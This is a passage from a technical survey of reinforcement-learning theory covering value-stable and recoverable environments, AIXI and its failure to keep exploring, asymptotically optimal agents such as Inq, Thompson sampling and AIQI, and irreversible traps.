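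Suppose the working hypothesis has a value of 0.5, the rival has a value of 0.8, and the test begins in round 1,000. If the reward averages 0.8 from then until round 3,000, the learner's overall average rises from 0.5 to 0.7. This cannot keep happening if the working hypothesis is true, because then no policy can earn more than 0.5 in the long run. If the reward repeatedly falls short of 0.8 during tests, the rival hypothesis cannot be true. So after finitely many tests, the history contradicts one of the two.

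The learner never tests candidates with a lower value than the working hypothesis. If the working hypothesis is true, the learner is already earning the most it can. If it is false, following its best policy or testing a more promising candidate will eventually show this. Once the true environment becomes the working hypothesis, it is never replaced, because the learner continues to test more promising candidates but they all fail.

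Value-stability limits the reward lost to failed tests. The learner has to allow a shortfall of $d(k)$ before it rejects the rival hypothesis, because earlier mistakes may have lowered the reward even if the hypothesis is true. After a failed test, it may lose another $d(k)$ while it returns to its previous level of reward. If $d(k) = \sqrt k$, these two losses total about 200 at round 10,000, or 2% of the rounds so far. At round one million, they total about 2,000, or 0.2%.

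For example, suppose the learner's working hypothesis, that its opponent plays tit-for-tat, is true, and the rival hypothesis is that the opponent always cooperates. The learner defects twice, earning 5 and then 1. The opponent's defection in the second round contradicts the rival hypothesis. The learner then cooperates, earning 0 in the third round and 3 in each later one. The test lowers its total payoff by 3 compared with cooperating throughout.

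If the environments involve chance, a history rarely contradicts a candidate outright. Ryabko and Hutter therefore use the ratio $\nu(h)/\xi(h)$, the factor by which the weight of candidate $\nu$ has changed since the start. This ratio stays above some positive number with probability 1 if $\nu$ is the true environment, and it goes to zero if the tests show $\nu$ to be false. The learner excludes candidates whose ratio is below a threshold. The threshold starts at 1/2, and the learner halves it whenever it has to exclude its working hypothesis. The learner may exclude the true environment at first, but the threshold eventually becomes low enough to readmit that environment.

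### A ladder of slot machines

Ryabko and Hutter use an infinite stack of slot machines, with machine 0 at the bottom, to separate the two conditions. Machine $i$ pays 1 with probability $\delta_i$ and otherwise 0. In each round, the learner can play the machine it is at, move up one machine, or move down. Moving earns nothing.

The optimum is the highest payout probability on the ladder, or the limit they approach if no machine is best. If $\delta_i = 1 - 1/(i+2)$, for example, every machine is better than the one below it. The best policy keeps climbing forever but stays longer and longer at each machine, so climbing takes a vanishing share of its time. This environment can't be described with a finite set of states.

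Suppose first that going down always takes the learner to the bottom. This environment is value-stable for any payout probabilities. The best policy can climb so slowly that it is never above rung $\sqrt t$ in round $t$. A learner that has played badly for 10,000 rounds can go to the bottom in one move and reach the right rung in about 100 more.

Now suppose going down moves the learner down only one rung, and machine 0 always pays while the others never do. A learner that has climbed for 10,000 rounds needs 10,000 rounds to get back to machine 0. The environment is recoverable, because a finite delay does not affect the long-run average, but it is not value-stable.

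A partner that uses fictitious play, and so responds to the learner's whole record of actions, can cause the same problem. Suppose the two players each earn 1 if they both choose action B, 1/2 if they both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If the learner has played A for 1,000 rounds, it has to play B for about 500 rounds without reward before the partner switches to B.

| Environment | Cost of recovering from $k$ bad rounds | Recoverable | Value-stable |
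|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | at most 3 | yes | yes |
| Markov decision process with diameter $D$ | about $D$ at most, on average | yes | yes |
| Ladder, down leads to the bottom | about $\sqrt k$ | yes | yes |
| Ladder, down leads one rung lower | up to $k$ | yes | not always |
| Fictitious play, as above | up to about $k/2$ | yes | no |
| Grim trigger | unlimited | no | no |

For environments that are not recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter define a weaker goal, a worst-case self-optimising policy, which only has to reach the average reward still attainable after any mistakes.

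### When recovery takes as long as the mistake

Learning can be impossible when the loss from recovery is proportional to $k$. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a class of environments that have two actions, *a* and *b*, and no observations apart from the reward.

In the first environment, $\nu_0$, action *a* always earns 1 and action *b* always earns 0. In each other environment $\nu_s$, where $s = 1, 2, \dots$, *a* also earns 1, but *b* earns 2 once the learner has taken *a* at least $s$ times and has taken *b* more times in a row than it has taken *a* in total. Until then, *b* earns 0, as in $\nu_0$.

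Each of these environments is recoverable. In $\nu_s$, a learner that has taken *a* for $k \ge s$ rounds can take *b* for slightly more than $k$ rounds and then earn 2 in every later round. It loses about $2k$ compared with a learner already earning 2.

But no policy is self-optimising for the whole class. Suppose a policy reaches the optimum in $\nu_1, \nu_2$ and so on. As long as *b* has given no reward, the learner can't tell any of these environments from $\nu_0$, so it must act the same way in all of them. To succeed in $\nu_{1000}$, it must at some point take *b* without reward more times than it has taken *a*, after taking *a* at least 1,000 times. In $\nu_0$, its average reward is then below 1/2. To succeed in $\nu_{1{,}000{,}000}$, it must do this again after taking *a* at least a million times, and so on. Its average in $\nu_0$ therefore falls below 1/2 infinitely often, although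 it could have received 1 in every round.

To avoid these losses, the learner must eventually stop running such tests for good, and it then fails in every $\nu_s$ with a large enough $s$. The early-stopping rule in step 3 of Ryabko and Hutter's policy doesn't help, because a test that ends early provides no information.

The same example shows that the limit on bad luck must be the same for every history. If $\varphi$ could depend on the history, the long wait for *b* to yield reward could count as bad luck, and the class would qualify even with $d = 0$.

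Without $\nu_0$, the class does have a self-optimising policy. The learner takes *a* once and *b* twice, then *a* some more and *b* for a longer run, and so on, until *b* gives a reward. In each $\nu_s$ with $s \ge 1$, this happens after finitely many rounds, and the learner then takes *b* forever. None of these environments is value-stable, so value-stability, though sufficient for learning, is not necessary. Whether a learner can succeed depends on the whole set of environments it must be prepared for, as well as on how each one responds to mistakes.

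Follow or Explore fails in a similar environment, Poland and Hutter's example in which a learner under punishment at time $t$ needs $t$ good rounds in a row to be released. Suppose the algorithm has two equally weighted experts, one that always behaves well and one that always behaves badly. If it is under punishment in round 10,000, it needs 10,000 good rounds in a row. In that time, random exploration alone would make it follow the bad expert about 450 times on average, and the chance that it never does so is less than one in $10^{190}$. The required run grows with time, and the exploration rate falls too slowly to compensate.

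But a learner with hypotheses could do well here. If it knows the rules but not which of the two actions brings punishment, it finds out within the first few rounds, while release still takes only a few good rounds, and then has no reason to try the bad action again.

### Uncountable classes

Ryabko and Hutter's theorem does not extend to all uncountable classes of value-stable environments. Suppose the learner predicts a sequence of zeros and ones, and earns 1 for each correct prediction. Each sequence is a passive environment, and if the learner knows the sequence, it can earn 1 in every round from any point on. But for every deterministic policy, there is a sequence whose next digit is always the opposite of the policy's prediction. The policy earns nothing on that sequence, so no deterministic policy is self-optimising for the class of all sequences.

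The sequences that a computer program can produce form a countable class, so a self-optimising policy exists for them, but no computer program can carry it out. If the policy were computable, the sequence that always contradicts it would also be computable and would therefore belong to the class.

Some other uncountable classes don't cause this problem. There are uncountably many Markov decision processes with ten states and ten actions, because the transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, but UCRL2 learns in all of them with a finite diameter. Two processes with nearly equal probabilities behave similarly, so data that support one also support its neighbours. The class of all sequences lacks this structure, so the first million digits of a sequence don't help predict the next digit.

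The Bayesian mixture can also cover a continuous family if an integral replaces the sum. Hutter expects most of the results to remain valid under mild conditions. The planner in Poland and Hutter's simulations used a mixture of this kind, with a uniform prior over all transition probabilities between the opponent's two moves. Its predictions follow a simple formula:

$$\frac{\text{number of times this move followed in the same situation} + 1}{\text{number of times the situation occurred} + 2}.$$

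If the opponent has cooperated in six of eight such situations, the formula gives a probability of 7/10. The learner could never recover from the reactions of some opponents in the family, but these opponents have a total prior probability of zero. Poland and Hutter report that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimising for the remaining opponents.

Alternatively, the learner can use only processes whose probabilities are rational numbers. These form a countable class and come arbitrarily close to every other process. Hutter considers this class rich enough in practice, although the theorem strictly applies only if the true probabilities are also rational.

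In 2008, Ryabko and Hutter thought that perhaps the main open problem was to replace countability with a more general condition. They also asked for necessary and sufficient conditions for a self-optimising policy to exist, and noted that nobody had found such conditions even for passive environments.

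## A universal Bayesian agent that may stop exploring

A learner that knows nothing about its environment could consider every environment that a computer program can simulate. There are countably many of these environments, so a Bayesian mixture can include them all. AIXI, an agent Hutter proposed in 2000, plans with such a mixture and gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones.

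The class includes both the grim trigger and the opponent who always cooperates, so it has no self-optimising policy, and Hutter's theorem about the Bayes-optimal policy does not apply. In much of the work on AIXI since then, researchers have looked for a weaker guarantee that it might still have.

### How AIXI chooses an action

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, write out the calculation in full. If the agent is in round $t$ and plans up to round $m$, it chooses

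$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_t+\dots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m\mid a_1\dots a_m).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **Evidence.** The last factor is the probability that candidate $\nu$ gives to all observations and rewards, past as well as future. A candidate that gave the actual past a low probability counts for little, which has the same effect as Bayes' rule.
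- **Simplicity.** $K(\nu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. If one environment needs a program ten bits longer than another, its weight is 1,024 times smaller.
- **Reward.** The square bracket adds up the rewards in one possible future.
- **Planning.** Each sum averages over what the environment might do next, and each maximum picks the agent's best action in response.

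No program can carry out this calculation, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. AIXI is therefore a mathematical ideal, useful for finding out what a Bayesian agent could achieve with unlimited computation.

AIXI predicts very well. If the true environment has a 1,000-bit program, the bound for Bayesian mixtures limits the total expected squared error of AIXI's predictions to at most 693, however long the interaction continues. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI also learns the true value of its own policy. But it does not generally learn the value of actions it never takes.

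### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two goals for a learner in such a large class. Both use discounted rewards. Let $\gamma_k$ be the weight of the reward in round $k$, and let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of the weights from round $t$ on, which must be finite. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Bigr].$$

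Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so late shortfalls are measured on the same scale as early ones. Let $V_\mu^*$ be the highest value any policy can achieve from the same history. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the shortfall $V_\mu^* - V_\mu^\pi$ goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average shortfall over all rounds so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal learner may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of rounds in which it makes them goes to zero.

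Both definitions compare the learner only with what it could still achieve from the history it has reached. After one defection against the grim trigger, the most a learner can earn is 1 per round, so one that defects forever has no shortfall. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that a learner could enter an inescapable "hell" and still count as optimal.

Without this concession, no learner could meet either definition, for the same reason that the class has no self-optimising policy.

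### Why exploration stops

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Orseau's proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, and its key step shows that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

A small example shows how this can happen. Action *up* always earns 0.5. Action *down* earns nothing for the first ten rounds in a row, and then earns either 1 in every further round or nothing at all. The agent gives the good outcome a probability of $p$ and discounts rewards by a factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per round. If the test fails, it goes back to *up*. Testing is worthwhile only if

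$$0.99^{10}\,\bigl(p + 0.5\,(1-p)\bigr) > 0.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 10.6%. An agent that starts with $p = 10\%$ never tries *down*. Since *up* earns the same in both cases, nothing it observes changes $p$. If the good outcome is the true one, the agent could achieve a value of 0.90 in every round, but it stays at 0.5 forever.

The agent is right not to explore, given its beliefs. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI solves the problem of exploration implicitly, because it looks for information only where it expects the information to increase its reward. They add that it naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough. In the example, though, the agent stops while still giving a 10% probability to a hypothesis that, if true, would let it nearly double its reward.

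### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, some choice of prior weights makes AIXI follow $\pi$ for as long as $\pi$ earns more than a small amount.

Let $\xi$ be an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent departs from $\pi$ even once, it receives zero reward forever. They then define a new mixture,

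$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

The predictions of $\nu$ and $\xi$ agree while the agent follows $\pi$, so its observations leave the probability of $\nu$ at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 per round under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

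With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent gives the threat a probability of 99.01%. Suppose $\pi$ earns 0.05 per round and the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts, correctly, that another action would earn 1 per round. The agent values that action at only 0.0099, so it follows $\pi$ forever and keeps earning 0.05 per round. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, a prior of this kind can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

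The prior comes from the programming language we use to measure program length, and any universal language is allowed. In Leike and Hutter's construction with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the new language makes ordinary programs only seven bits longer. Such a change hardly matters for prediction, because it adds only a constant to the bound on errors, but it can permanently determine an agent's behaviour.

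Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ rounds. Every program in the language begins with $m$ random bits, which scramble the agent's actions. All sequences of actions then have the same expected results, so every policy is optimal under this prior.

Neither prior is natural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike extended the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain the mixture. An agent with a one-round horizon is immune to the dogmatic prior because it ignores later rewards. A Bayesian agent with a growing horizon is also immune if all its hypotheses are Markov decision processes in which it can always reach every state.

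### What discounting allows

Lattimore and Hutter studied deterministic policies in the class of all deterministic computable environments. They found that whether a different agent could do better than AIXI depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

Strong asymptotic optimality is impossible for any computable discount function. For example, suppose *up* always earns 0.5, *down* always earns 0, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A run of 28 *downs* reduces the value at its start to at most 0.38, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making such runs. Now take a second environment that is identical until after the policy's last such run, but in which 28 *downs* in a row then make every further *down* earn 1. The policy never makes another such run, so its value stays at or below 0.5, when it could be 0.75.

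Weak optimality is possible with geometric discounting, where $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$. Lattimore and Hutter's policy normally acts as if the true environment were the first one on its list that fits the history. In round $n$, it starts a burst of about $\ln n$ random actions with probability $1/n$. These bursts take up only about 100 of the first million rounds, so they hardly affect the average. But they keep getting longer, and some burst eventually reveals any reward that a fixed-length sequence of actions can unlock.

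The end may be very far off. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the next 229 rounds contain 90% of the remaining weight, and bursts of that length begin only around round $e^{229}$, a number with 100 digits. The policy is also not computable. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. Their proof uses the same kind of argument as the one about predicting computable sequences.

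Weak optimality can also fail if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. With $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, for example, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. Suppose *up* earns 0.5 and *down* earns 0.25, but a run of *downs* from some round $t$ to round $2t$ might unlock a reward of 1. If it does, the run has a value of 0.625, which is more than *up* earns, so the agent has a reason to test for the reward. But by the time each test ends, it has taken up half of the agent's life. An agent that keeps testing when there is no such reward repeatedly lowers its average value to at least 1/64 below the optimum, and one that stops testing misses the reward if it appears later.

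### Optimistic agents

One way to keep exploring is to act on the most promising hypothesis instead of an average. UCRL2 does this for finite Markov decision processes. In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), Sunehag and Hutter apply the same idea to finite classes of arbitrary environments. In a deterministic class, the agent works roughly as follows:

1. Among the candidates that fit the history, find the one with the highest attainable value.
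2. Follow the best policy for this candidate until an observation contradicts it.
3. Remove every contradicted candidate and return to step 1.

In the example with *up* and *down*, this agent tries *down* however small the prior probability that it leads to a reward of 1, because 1 is more than 0.5. After ten rounds, the agent has either received the reward or ruled out that hypothesis.

This argument also limits the number of errors. As long as observations match the chosen candidate, the agent receives the reward that the candidate predicts, which is at least as much as it could get in the true environment. Its value can be more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum only if a contradiction comes within the next $H$ rounds, where $H$ is long enough that all later rewards together count for at most $\varepsilon$. With $N$ candidates, there are at most $N-1$ contradictions, so there are at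 most $(N-1)H$ such rounds. For 1,000 candidates, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 230,000 rounds.

If the environments involve chance, a single observation rarely eliminates a candidate. Sunehag and Hutter still prove asymptotic optimality for finite classes, but they leave error bounds for this case to future work. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (2013), by Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, gives such a bound. Their algorithm, MERL, takes a list of $N$ arbitrary environments, a permitted error and a permitted probability of failure. With high probability, the agent's policy is worse than optimal by more than the permitted error in only a bounded number of rounds.

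Both approaches extend to infinite classes that are *compact*. For any required accuracy, such a class has a finite list of environments that includes a close enough approximation to every environment in the class, and MERL's bound depends on the length of this list. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag show that in general no finite bound exists for classes that are not compact. The class of all computable environments has no finite bound, as the example of predicting binary digits shows. For every $n$, programs can produce all $2^n$ possible sequences of the first $n$ digits, and any method gets only half the digits right on average over these sequences.

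### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends posterior sampling from Markov decision processes to any countable class of environments. The agent again draws one candidate environment at random. It follows that environment's best policy for one *effective horizon*, a stretch of rounds that contains almost all of the remaining discount weight, and then draws again.

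The agent needs to keep following its policy because some rewards come only after a long run of actions. If a candidate has a 10% probability and its policy takes ten rounds to produce a reward, the agent completes the policy after one draw in ten. An agent that drew a new candidate every round might complete it only once in ten billion attempts.

This agent also overcomes the dogmatic prior. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about one draw in 100 selects an environment other than the threatening one. If the best policy for that environment departs from $\pi$ and still earns a reward, the reward refutes the threat.

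Leike and colleagues prove that for any countable class containing the true environment, the expected shortfall goes to zero, a property they call *asymptotic optimality in mean*. The proof relies on a Bayesian mixture learning to predict the results of the agent's own behaviour, which here includes following the best policy of every candidate that remains plausible. If a candidate's probability stays above 5%, the agent draws it twice in a row with a probability of at least 1 in 400. The prediction error for that candidate's policy is then at most 400 times the overall error, which goes to zero. Eventually, each of these policies has about the same value under all plausible candidates, so whichever candidate the agent draws, it does nearly as well as if it had drawn the true environment.

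However, this does not make the agent strongly optimal. It may keep drawing a wrong candidate, though less and less often, and each such draw commits it to a whole horizon of possibly bad actions. Leike and colleagues also think a concrete rate of convergence is probably impossible for classes this large.

Low regret requires a further condition. An agent that always defects against the grim trigger soon has no shortfall, but its regret grows by 2 per round forever. Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is recoverable and, with some minor conditions on the discount function, prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

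### Inq

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that explores more when it has more to learn. The agent, called the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy, as AIXI does, but sometimes takes an action chosen for the information it is likely to provide.

Inq measures information by how much its probabilities change. If the agent observes $h'$ after the history $h$, its *information gain* is

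$$\mathrm{IG}(h'\mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu\mid hh')\,\ln\frac{w(\nu\mid hh')}{w(\nu\mid h)},$$

where $w(\nu \mid h)$ is the probability of environment $\nu$ after history $h$. If two hypotheses are equally likely and an experiment will decide between them, the expected gain is 0.69. If one of them already has a probability of 99%, it is only 0.056.

Because some experiments take several rounds, Inq considers *expeditions* of every length $m$. An expedition is a plan for the next $m$ rounds that maximises the expected information gain. In each round, Inq takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

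$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term limits exploration to one half for one-round expeditions, one twelfth for each two-round expedition, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 1. Inq also considers expeditions that could have begun in earlier rounds, since otherwise it might never complete a long one.

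The agent never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-round expedition, it may have to choose it separately in each round, with a probability of at most 1/36 each time. An agent that did commit would have the same problem as Thompson sampling: it would keep returning to situations in which it faced a long run of bad actions, and its value would drop each time.

Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the expected gain from a departure that would settle the question is about 0.056. With $\eta = 1$, one-round expeditions alone would then make Inq depart from $\pi$ in about 1 in 18 rounds.

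Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon stays bounded. Their prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, so the amount Inq expects to learn by exploring goes to zero, and so does its probability of exploring. But as long as an expedition would teach it something, Inq has some chance of completing it. In the end, it can predict the results of every plan within its horizon and choose the best one.

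This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem, which covers only deterministic policies. A deterministic agent either makes a run of 28 *downs* or does not, while a random one can make such runs increasingly unlikely without ever ruling them out. For example, an agent that chooses *down* in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/28}$ makes infinitely many runs of 28, even though that probability goes to zero. The probability is still 61% at round one million and falls to 1% only at round $10^{56}$.

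### Predicting returns without a model

AIXI, Inq and the Thompson sampler all keep hypotheses about how the environment responds. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that a learner can come close to strong optimality without them. Their agent, AIQI, predicts only its own *return*, which is the discounted reward it will receive if it takes a certain action now and then continues with its usual policy. It works as follows:

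1. For each possible action, predict the return over the next $H$ rounds, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. The prediction is a Bayesian mixture of many candidate predictors, each of which may use the whole history.
2. With probability $1-\tau$, take the action with the highest predicted return. Otherwise, take an action at random.
3. When the rewards for a past action are complete, add its actual return to the record, update the weights of the predictors, and return to step 1.

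The delay in step 3 causes a technical difficulty because the agent learns the return from round $t$ only after $H$ rounds. Kim and Lee solve this by giving the agent $N > H$ separate mixtures. Each mixture predicts returns only in every $N$th round, so the results of its previous predictions are always available before it predicts again.

AIQI never simulates the environment or plans ahead. If its predictions are accurate, it takes nearly the best action at each step, given how it will behave later. Kim and Lee show that this is enough to make its behavior nearly optimal overall, because an agent's shortfall is at most the loss from its present choice plus $\gamma$ times its expected shortfall in the next round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.001 in every round adds up to a shortfall of at most 0.1.

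The main assumption, called a *grain of truth*, is that the candidate predictors include the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the correct prediction of AIQI's returns depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictions. Kim and Lee use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The predictors that can be built with such an oracle include the correct one, as long as the environment can also be built with one.

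Under this assumption, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, Kim and Lee can choose the settings so that the agent's shortfall is eventually at most $\varepsilon$, with probability 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the theorem requires a horizon of 917 rounds, 10,000 levels of return, 1,307 mixtures and at most one random action in 10,000 rounds. Suppose that reward again depends on 28 *downs* in a row and that the agent's predictions favour *up*. The agent then has to choose *down* by chance 28 times in a row, with a probability of about $10^{-120}$. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and this example suggests that the wait could be extremely long.

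Kim and Lee conclude that an agent can be asymptotically optimal without an explicit model of the environment. That follows from the theorem, but AIQI still depends on Bayesian induction over a huge class of hypotheses, which are about returns rather than the environment.

Modelling the environment also gives AIXI one advantage over AIQI. If some policy can learn to act optimally from a record of another player's behaviour, AIXI can too, because it can work out from the record how the environment responds. AIQI may instead learn how much each action is worth when followed by the other player's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that it can then remain suboptimal, even in a class where learning from such a record is possible.

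Their proof also repairs an earlier result about Self-AIXI, a 2023 agent that has a model of the environment but predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. The original proof of optimality relied on assumptions that its authors had not justified. Self-AIXI with a constant rate of random exploration comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum without those assumptions.

The guarantees compare as follows:

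| Agent | Class of environments | Asymptotic optimality | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | all computable | not even weak | any fixed prior can fail |
| Lattimore and Hutter's bursts | deterministic, computable | weak | geometric |
| Optimistic agents | finite or compact | yes, with error bounds in some cases | geometric |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class | in mean | any with a finite sum |
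| Inq | all computable | strong | horizon must not keep growing |
| AIQI | any with a grain of truth | strong, to within $\varepsilon$ | geometric or faster |

### Environments that contain other learners

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, still treat AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. They call it optimal only in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. Other agents may earn more in a particular environment. They report that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation to keep improving steadily, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also note that many researchers consider the choice of programming language irrelevant in the limit. This is reasonable for prediction, but the dogmatic prior is a counterexample for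 agents that act.

Another problem arises when the environment contains a second agent of the same kind. Ng and colleagues explain that AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable. Two AIXI agents therefore lack a "grain of truth" about each other, meaning that they give no positive probability to each other's actual strategies. This means they don't meet a condition of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's theorem about repeated games. The theorem says that if each player has a grain of truth about the others and plays a best response to its beliefs, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

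Reflective oracles help here too, because a class of environments that includes programs that consult such an oracle can also include other agents that consult it. Ng and colleagues cite a solution of this kind that uses Thompson sampling. Kim and Lee show that a group of AIQI agents with a grain of truth also approaches a Nash equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$. The equilibrium may still be poor, such as mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

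AIXI has hypotheses about its environment but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside that environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) instead give agents hypotheses about a whole *universe* that includes themselves, so the agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent can then treat its own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. If two identical copies play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each expects the other to make the same choice, so each expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

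Reflective oracles allow these agents to satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for a class that includes all computable universes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' play approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs about itself and the others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents never try.

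## A first choice that cannot be undone

Suppose a learner must choose between two doors that look the same, and can never choose again. Behind one door it earns 1 in every round, starting with the first. Behind the other it never earns anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

In this problem, no policy can guarantee an expected regret below $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. The learner has observed nothing when it chooses, so it picks the left door with the same probability $p$ wherever heaven is. Its expected regret is $(1-p)T$ if heaven is on the left and $pT$ if heaven is on the right. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. A learner that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of exactly $T/2$ in both worlds.

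After one round, the learner knows which world it is in. If it could then change doors, it would lose 1 from a wrong guess instead of $T$.

Hell is a *trap*, a situation that the learner can enter by mistake and after which it can never again get good reward. Mutual defection with the grim-trigger opponent is another.

### Why a learner in hell counts as successful

Several common measures of performance do not penalize a learner for being in hell. Its external regret there is zero because every action earns nothing. It is also asymptotically optimal, because the definition compares what it earns only with what it could still earn from its present situation.

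Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes the same problem in some work on episodic learning. One definition of regret compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode, taking the learner's behaviour in earlier episodes as given. A learner that falls into a trap in the third episode therefore has no regret from the fourth on. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret in this sense, over a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

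### What endless exploration leads to

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a similar result for environments with no limit on how they depend on the past. They consider a learner that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, as their own agent Inq is for suitable discounting. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the value of the learner's policy does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, the learner must try everything infinitely often. For a plan that consists of a single action, the argument runs as follows:

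1. Suppose a certain kind of situation keeps recurring, but the learner takes a certain action in it only nine times.
2. Imagine another environment that behaves identically until the tenth time, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. This environment is computable, and nothing in the learner's history contradicts it.
3. In the imagined environment, the learner could reach a value of 1 whenever the situation recurs. It keeps earning less, so its shortfall does not go to zero, and it is not asymptotically optimal after all.

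Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to plans of any fixed length by induction. Suppose one such plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the learner each time the learner tries it. The chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The learner can avoid destruction only if its opportunities to carry out the plan come to an end. The theorem is therefore that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

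Cohen and colleagues call a learner "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They explain that an ordinary person or an autopilot always has some means of self-destruction, so losing every one would require a drastic loss of abilities. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had such means.

The theorem concerns the limit and does not establish how soon destruction comes. It also applies to every event, including harmless and desirable ones. The proof assumes that the learner cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A learner that knows some actions never lead to heaven has no reason to keep trying them. For weakly asymptotically optimal learners, the result covers only opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of rounds.

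AIXI avoids this outcome because it may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues now consider reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he could never rule out that he was missing a huge benefit.

### Assuming that the learner can recover

Most of the theory excludes traps. UCRL2 assumes a finite diameter, Ryabko and Hutter's main theorem assumes value-stability, and many other results assume that the learner is reset to its starting point after each episode.

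Recent work on decision processes still relies on such conditions. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives an example in which the process reaches one of two final states before the learner can discover the right action. It also shows that learning is possible if every candidate process is weakly communicating.

Cohen and colleagues object that wrongly assuming a world has no traps does more damage than most false assumptions. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often performs only slightly worse when the real noise isn't normal, but one designed for a world without traps may enter a trap it cannot leave.

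### Lowering the target

Ryabko and Hutter instead keep the traps and ask for less. Let $V_\nu^*(h)$ be the highest long-run average reward that the learner can still be certain of reaching in environment $\nu$ after the history $h$. The *worst-case optimal value* is the lowest such number over all finite histories:

$$W_\nu^* = \inf_h V_\nu^*(h).$$

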